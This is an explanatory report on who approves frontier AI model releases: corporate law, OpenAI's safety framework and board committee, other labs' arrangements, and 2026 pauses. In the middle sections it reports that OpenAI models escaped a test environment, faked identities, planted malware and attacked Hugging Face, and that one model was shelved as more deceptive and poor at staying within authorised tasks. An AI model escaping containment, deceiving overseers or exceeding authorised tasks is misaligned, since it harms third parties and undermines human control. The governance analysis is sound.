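# Who Approves the Release of a Frontier AI Model: Boards, Chief Executives and Outside Bodies

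## What a release decision is and who in a company can make it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A few companies build these models, and each must decide when a new one is ready, who may use it and under what safeguards. A release decision is the decision to open a model to wider use. Depending on the company, it may rest with the chief executive, a committee of directors, a founder who controls the votes or, in part, a body outside the company.

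Lawmakers define frontier models more exactly than common usage does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, applies to the models covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, which define them partly by the computing power used to train them. The document is a safety framework, a published statement of which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of them. Test scores alone do not settle whether a model meets those conditions, so it matters who makes the judgement. OpenAI describes its own finding on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment".

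### From staff use to published weights

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deploying a frontier model as the equivalent of releasing a product in other industries. The company assesses the risk, finds it acceptable and then chooses a suitable way to release the model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers), downloadable, and fully open. Four steps matter most for the question of who decides: letting the company's own staff use the model, giving access to selected outsiders, opening it to the public, and publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

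Release also differs from access, though people often use the words interchangeably. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), a release decision settles whether a component of a system is available and to whom. Access is whether people can then use it, which depends on their resources and skills, and on how useful the component is to them. For example, a company might publish weights that only the owner of a data centre can run.

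Evidence from 2026 suggests that letting staff use a model can be risky even though the model stays inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had exposed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and that the company had paused access as a result. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Both are the company's accounts of its own problems, which it had little reason to exaggerate.

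*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why outsiders find internal deployment hard to supervise. Staff may use a differently configured model, give it privileged access to company systems and put it to high-stakes uses, while governments and the public see almost nothing. A drug company, by contrast, must send its trial protocols to the American regulator before testing begins. OpenAI now treats staff use as a separate release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before employees receive a model, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. Employees can then use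 it with access to the internet and company systems.

The next two steps, limited and public access, usually leave the model on computers the developer controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, because the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a problem appears. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the same idea to Shevlane's "structured access", in which the developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so it can monitor use and revoke access. Withdrawing the model becomes more disruptive as customers build products on it, but remains possible. Withdrawal prevents further use but doesn't undo harm already done, such as damage to a hospital's network that somebody used the model to break into.

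Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a safer version. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* therefore recommends publishing weights only after a period of closed release, and only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Seger and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises, advise against unrestricted release for the most capable models. Solaiman describes a tension between mitigating risk and concentrating power, since a company that keeps its best model closed also keeps it to itself. That is a real argument for publishing, but publication still cannot be undone, so a company may reasonably want more people to agree to it than to a reversible step.

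### Who may decide under Delaware law

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its General Corporation Law is the usual starting point for determining who in a company may make which decisions. Other states have equivalents of the law's central provision, according to Open Casebook, a library of free legal textbooks.

Authority begins with the shareholders, who elect the directors for one-year terms unless the company has staggered its board, as a Delaware court explained in *Roven v. Cotter*. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason, although on a staggered board they generally need cause. Shareholders cannot manage the business, however. Under Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the company's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of a board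 of directors", except where the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. A charter may give powers of the board to some other person, and on that wording it could bar the release of any model until a named outside body has agreed.

Under section 141(c), a board can delegate nearly all of its authority to a committee of one or more directors. In a company formed since July 1996, the committee may not change the bylaws, and it may not approve or recommend matters that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as a merger. Neither restriction covers product releases, so a committee can have full power to approve or stop one. The board also relies on officers, above all the chief executive. Under section 142, the bylaws and board resolutions set the officers' duties.

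These provisions do not require a board to vote on a product, and in most companies it never does. Management ordinarily decides when to launch. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, gives long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives as examples of board business, and notes that directors must rely on subordinates because they cannot spend unlimited time on each decision. Boards play a similar role in young companies with outside investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes start-up boards that hire and fire senior managers, approve pay and budgets, and advise on large questions such as a sale of the company. Investors in these companies often hold board seats and vetoes over certain major corporate actions.

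A release therefore falls to the chief executive by default. Directors who dislike the result can replace the chief executive or pass a resolution that reserves future release decisions to themselves. The default is sensible for most products, because launches are frequent, managers know the product far better than directors do, and a refund or a patch can usually fix a bad launch. It suits frontier models less well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses models that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which a refund could not put right. Managers still know these models better than directors do, however, so any body that reviews their decisions needs some way to make up the difference.

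### Directors' duties and two kinds of company

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The courts have also extended the duty of loyalty to include a duty of oversight, which concerns systems for reporting serious risks.

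Delaware courts start from a presumption in favor of a board's decisions, called the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess them, even if the decision turns out to have been unwise. Directors fail the test of care only if they were grossly negligent, and even then the company's charter can spare them from paying damages. Directors who study the evidence, hold a model back and lose a quarter's sales have much the same protection as directors who study it and release the model. Directors may also rely in good faith on what officers tell them, though *The Delaware Way* adds that they should read such information critically.

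A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* protects a director whose balancing is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so members of the public who stand to gain from the stated benefit cannot. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

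A Delaware court first examined this protection in depth in July 2026, in a dispute over a rescue financing at MPower Financing. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that the court freed directors of public benefit corporations from the ordinary duty to seek the highest price in a sale of control. The court then dismissed the claims against the committee that had approved the deal, because the plaintiffs conceded that its members were disinterested and did not challenge how they had balanced the different interests. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning, if applied to a model release, would give directors wide discretion to put safety ahead of revenue without giving anyone outside the company a way to make them do so.

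In a company with dual-class shares, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. A founder with enough votes can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise the founder. Section 141(d) also lets a charter give one class of shares its own right to elect directors, or give a particular director more than one vote.

### Five powers over a release

Company documents tend to describe control over releases in words like "oversight" and "review", which can mean several things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, "provides oversight". That phrase doesn't make clear whether the committee can halt a release, but it can, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical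 of the company's restructuring. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, commits the company only to presenting the committee with any material changes to the framework.

A body can have any of five distinct powers over a release. With the power to advise, it can give an opinion, which the decision-maker is free to ignore. A right to be informed entitles it only to the facts. With an approval right, the release cannot go ahead until the body agrees. A veto lets the body stop a release that someone else has decided on, but the release goes ahead if the body does nothing. A power to reverse lets it withdraw a model that is already in use.

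Suppose a company plans to release a model to the public on Thursday, hosted on its own servers. On Tuesday its testers find that about one attempt in twenty gets past the safeguard against cyberattacks. The chief executive considers this tolerable and wants to keep the date. A committee of three directors would ask for another month's work if it met. By default, Delaware requires a majority of a committee's members to be present for it to act, so this one needs two. The outcome depends on which power the committee holds and whether two of its members can be reached in time.

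| Power of the committee | Two members meet on Wednesday and object | Two members are out of reach until Monday |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | The chief executive reads the objection and may release on Thursday anyway | The model goes out on Thursday without the advice |
| To be informed | The model goes out; members can only take their worry to the full board | The model goes out; members read the test report on Monday |
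| To approve in advance | No release | No release until the committee has met and agreed |
| To veto | No release | The model goes out on Thursday |
| To reverse afterwards | The model goes out; the committee can then order its withdrawal | The model goes out; withdrawal can come on Monday at the earliest |

An approval right and a veto give the same result if the committee does its work on time. If the committee is late or absent, the model is held back under an approval right and released under a veto. An approval right therefore gives the chief executive a reason to bring the committee the facts promptly, while a veto gives a reason to delay, since delay favours release. If nobody tells the three directors about Tuesday's test, their veto is no more useful than if two of them were out of reach.

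How far a release can be reversed depends on which step the company has taken. In the example, if the members return on Monday, the public will have had the model for at least four days, but the company can still cut off access. If the company had instead published the weights on Thursday, the committee could order the files removed from the company's website on Monday, but everyone who had downloaded them would still have the model.

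## Release decided by the chief executive on internal advice

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes in some detail how a chief executive decides to release a frontier model. The second version, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each danger. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new one. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

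### From test results to a go/no-go decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer outside the company. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) is a substantial advance, the procedure applies even when only staff will use it. It also applies to major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members come from different departments, decides whether the framework applies.

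OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send the report to the SAG. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators or a laboratory study.

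A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information. The SAG reads the two reports together. It also considers what rival companies' models already let people do, since a release adds less risk if the same help is available elsewhere. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release.

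OpenAI asks its safety advisers to make their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is understandable in a company that releases models often, but it means the advisers have already allowed for the drawbacks of delay before the chief executive weighs them again.

The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who decides when the group cannot agree. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The SAG therefore has the right to be informed and to advise, but not to approve or veto. The board may reverse a decision, and its Safety and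 Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports.

The filibuster clause sensibly prevents a slow or divided SAG from blocking a release by never finishing its review. But it also lets the chief executive go ahead before hearing the group's advice, and the framework does not limit this to emergencies. Emergencies have a separate fast track, under which the SAG can be asked to handle a report urgently.

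The chief executive's authority extends to the framework itself. As with releases, the SAG recommends changes and leadership decides. Leadership can also relax the safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

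OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, the company publishes its reasons. But it does not commit to telling the public when the chief executive overrules the SAG, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how often this happens.

### A rewrite that had not appeared by early November

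In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, published the same day, refers readers to Appendix B for the details of who decides. It also adds a useful requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

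OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no model with Critical capability and expected to update its framework before it had one. The 2025 version was still in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later OpenAI announced that the framework would "evolve". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite of a document that mostly dated back to 2023, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that the company was preparing a new version.

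In this situation, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped a large share of the work on Astra but let training and evaluation continue where they met its strictest security requirements. Those requirements may have amounted to a Critical standard. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leadership, which also had the most to lose from a complete halt.

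No new Preparedness Framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. Appendix B therefore still seems to be the latest published account of who at OpenAI decides on a release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that its own results supported the company's Critical rating for the model. The April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check that release.

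### Who decides at six other companies

All twelve companies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had some provision for accountability in December 2025, but they divided the responsibilities differently. The table shows the arrangements that OpenAI and six other companies set out in their published 2025 frameworks.

| Company and framework | Who advises | Who decides | Board's part |
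|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Oversight through the SSC; may reverse |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports; internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Told before release, as is the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Teams that test models and draft response plans | Staff councils approve the response plan | None stated |
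| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Research and product teams; reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | None stated |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | None stated |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | The evaluation team | Senior leadership | None stated |
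| xAI, Risk Management Framework | "Risk owners" responsible for particular risks | Nobody named for the release as a whole | None stated |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, unlike OpenAI's, needed a second person's approval on paper to train or deploy a model. That approval came from the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. The policy had no rule for a disagreement between the two, so the check was most effective when the officer was willing to refuse the boss. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors. At OpenAI, the chief executive can make such changes on the SAG's advice. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 with a third version built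 around regular risk reports, so the table shows the rules from the year before.

Google DeepMind spreads the decision most widely. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, the company writes a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council must approve the plan. A council can wait out an impatient executive. But under the "such as" wording, management can choose which council to ask, and approving a plan for dealing with a risk is a narrower task than approving a release.

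Microsoft and Amazon follow the ordinary corporate pattern, in which specialists make a recommendation and senior executives accept or reject it. At Amazon, a report that a model has crossed a threshold goes to the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, as well as to the senior vice president whose team built the model and who most wants to release it. Meta refers only to "a leadership team". None of the seven frameworks requires the directors to agree before a release.

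### Models withheld and training paused in 2026

Executives do not always approve a release, so their advisers' opinions can matter. In 2026, executives at two companies held back models or stopped work on them.

In April, Anthropic declined to offer its new model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore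 had about two months with Mythos Preview before the public could use a model of its class. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the decision to restrict it would have belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but accounts of the decision tend to name only the company.

OpenAI's August pause came after its models escaped from their test environment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the models coordinated for months, faked identities and planted malware. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning,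 in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced all this on 18 August.

OpenAI wrote that these steps came at great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It is not publicly known who ordered the slowdown. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters about it, but The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

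A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the company's announcement in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) and linked it to a growing number of reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. Again, the company announced the pause without naming any individual as the decision-maker.

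OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Jain explained the decision, but Appendix B gave it to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. The company released other models of the same generation, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

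GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in favour of the existing arrangement. Internal tests found a problem before any customer had the model, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch as a result. The August and September pauses came only after something had gone wrong, and in August another company was the victim. Outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG recommended against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and Altman agreed, or whether the proposal never reached that stage.

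### Several managers with a veto over training

On 28 September OpenAI also published guidelines that would take some of this discretion away from any single executive, though only for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that OpenAI should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments that an activity's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI conceded that it could not yet match the rigour of those industries.

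*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI approves a training run. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. A different employee then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and sets out both in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior managers, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

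Under the guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the handling of any incident, and their performance reviews take both into account. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The SSC gets access to the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI had begun implementing the recommendations and expected to keep adjusting them.

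This is a real change from Appendix B, under which no adviser can stop anything. But the veto covers only training, so a model could finish training with every manager's consent, show worrying behaviour in its final tests, and still be released on the chief executive's decision alone. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether a run must wait until every manager has replied, and whether Altman could override a refusal.

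The vetoes are less independent than you would expect from their number. A head of research who is responsible for a run has a reason to want it to continue, even if their performance review rewards caution, and all of the managers work under the chief executive. The dissent report may be more useful than an extra veto, because it requires somebody to look for reasons to stop and the training team to reply in writing.

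Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases are a sound basis for these decisions. He writes that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. They would then approve much the same conduct as would have happened without them. He is criticising a scheme in which outside auditors judge the argument, but his objection applies at least as strongly when the reviewers are the company's own managers. It is weaker against using safety cases to find specific faults, such as a hole in a test environment, because a dissenter can point to these without a general theory of safety.

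### What one executive brings to the decision

Defenders of executive discretion usually argue first that the chief executive is well informed. The chief executive hears from the testers, engineers, sales staff and lawyers, and can see that a delay which seems harmless to the safety team would leave customers with an older, less secure model. This argument has some merit, but the most important thing to know is whether a given safeguard works, and the chief executive learns that second-hand too, from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

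The Next Web makes a related argument for placing risk specialists inside the teams that build models. Warnings sent to a central safety department can be filed without anyone acting on them, while specialists working next to the engineers can act on what they find. That is a good reason to keep technical judgement close to the work, but it doesn't justify leaving one person free to ignore that judgement.

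The need for speed is a better argument for letting a chief executive stop a model than for letting one release it, and OpenAI's experience suggests that even an emergency stop does not need the chief executive. Under the company's monitoring rules of August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that by November jobs stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, and that research jobs could have their model output cut off within 35 seconds of an order.

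Releases are seldom that urgent. An extra week of review usually costs revenue and little else. The exception is a model that defenders need quickly, for instance to find flaws in hospital software before criminals do. Anthropic met that need in April with limited access. A company can therefore give many people the power to stop a release and still require several to agree before it goes ahead.

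The argument from accountability is the most attractive of the three. A chief executive who signs alone is clearly responsible for the decision, whereas committee members can blame one another. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, also wants a named person on every consequential decision, and argues that a company's answer to the question of who can say no should include a name, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The August pause has dates, a length of two weeks and a stop that plainly worked, but no named person.

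That omission recurs throughout the year. Appendix B lets the chief executive delegate the decision, and OpenAI does not commit to naming the delegate. Nobody outside the company can be sure who paused training in August or September, or who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Only people who know who made a decision can hold that person accountable, and here that may be the board at most.

### Revenue targets and chosen advisers

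The person who decides on a release is also responsible for the company's income. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, with annualised revenue above $40 billion by August, and Altman had told staff to drop side projects and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, according to The Next Web. Test results for a frontier model are often ambiguous, and even someone acting in good faith has a reason to read them generously when there is a launch date to keep.

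The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) provides direct evidence of that pressure. It reports that two employees raised the alarm with top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. They put release dates ahead of a specific warning that turned out to be right. This doesn't show a chief executive overruling the SAG, because the warnings concerned the security of the company's tests, not the release of a particular model. Together with the pauses that followed, the episode suggests that executives respond better to accidents than to colleagues' warnings about them.

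A SAG member would know from the start that anyone who objects too often can be left out when the one-year term ends. The people who supply the group with evidence also depend on management. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. On either account, management can reorganize the advisory structure as it likes. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said that after an earlier round of departures, OpenAI's formal safety governance mattered more but had become "increasingly opaque".

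In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three have a grievance, and the facts remain in dispute. But even a justified dismissal can make the remaining staff more cautious, and the chief executive may then not hear their concerns.

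David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he quit, has argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which responded to the framework's first version, made a more modest proposal. It recommended that four separate groups sign off on any potentially risky deployment, and that each be able to call a halt in an emergency. It compared the framework's rules to those behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it.

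The comparison is partly fair, because the engineers had the relevant knowledge and managers under pressure to launch made the decision. But giving advisers a veto could also change who is appointed. A chief executive who can ignore the SAG may be content to appoint stubborn critics to it, since they can't stop a release. If they could, the chief executive would have a strong reason to choose more accommodating people. Unless someone else appoints the advisers, the veto could therefore go to people who are less inclined to use it.

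## A board safety committee that can stop a release

The board appoints the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), who are all directors, whereas the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). When the SSC started in 2024, it could only advise, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Since October 2025, agreements with two states have guaranteed the committee the power to halt a release.

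### How the committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board had the power to stop a release before it had a safety committee. In December 2023, shortly after the board briefly removed Altman, OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework let the board hold back a model that the company's leadership considered safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The full board held this power, with no committee to study the test results for it.

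OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Bret Taylor led it, and the other directors on it were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also had seats, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. It was a weak check on management because Altman and several of his senior staff were helping to review their own work. Altman was still a member when OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

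The review led to changes in the committee. In September 2024 Kolter became its chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as the other members. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had left and that the committee could now delay a launch until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) qualified this power, which the committee would hold "along with the full board". That could mean that either body may delay a model, or that the committee needs the board's support to do so.

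OpenAI also promised to have company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and to send it reports on models already in use. It promised a single framework with criteria for a successful launch, which the committee would approve. But the second version of the Preparedness Framework, published seven months later, gave the company's leadership the final decision on changes.

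### The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects, with no more control over the business than a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, resisted. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares that proposal with the outcome. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors of the business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

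Clause 8 of a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations balance those against other interests. The same rule covers all decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) make in that role.

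This is a stricter duty than most company directors have, but it doesn't always favour caution. A director could sincerely argue that humanity gains from an early release, or that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission without the revenue. Clause 8 rules out profit only as an end, not as a means. The duty's effect also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

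Under clause 9, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In their ordinary sense, those words mean that a model cannot be released until the committee agrees. But the right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the power OpenAI had described until then was a power to delay, which is closer to a veto. The contract should settle whether a release needs the committee's approval or the committee can only delay it. OpenAI had to give the Attorney General a copy, but it has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority.

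Under clause 10, the chair of the SSC cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive and anything else they are sent about safety. As chair, Kolter can therefore question the directors without sharing their responsibility for the company's profits. The clause gives him no right to material that managers keep from the board, although clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, research and model access that the Foundation reasonably needs.

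Clause 11, the clearest of the five provisions on the committee, lets the SSC require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. This extends the committee's remit well beyond the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework covers. For example, the committee could stop the release of a chatbot that worsened its users' mental health, even if the chatbot passed every test under the framework. Kolter takes this broad view too. He told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

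Clause 14 required at least one more director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

Delaware obtained matching commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the SSC a "critical decision maker" and also says it can halt releases that meet the thresholds. Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are everyone.

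The attorneys general give the committee's duties a force that a company policy lacks. Not For Private Gain points out that the public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance their duties, but that the Foundation's directors answer to the attorneys general, who could in principle go to court if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need the state's consent. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases, however, would breach the agreement.

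### A mismatch with the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, six months before the agreements, describes the directors' powers differently. The differences matter most when the committee has not acted by the planned launch date.

| Document | Who can intervene | If nobody has acted by the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | The board, by reversing leadership's decision | The model goes out |
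| California agreement, clause 11 | The SSC, by requiring safeguards or halting the release | The model goes out |
| California agreement, clause 9 | The SSC, through its contract with the company | The model waits, if "approval right" has its ordinary meaning |

A board that reverses the decision before launch has in effect vetoed the release, but the framework does not require OpenAI to give the directors time to do so. It is also unclear which board the framework now refers to, because OpenAI had one board in April 2025 and has two today. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework mentions neither the new structure nor the SSC's power to halt a release.

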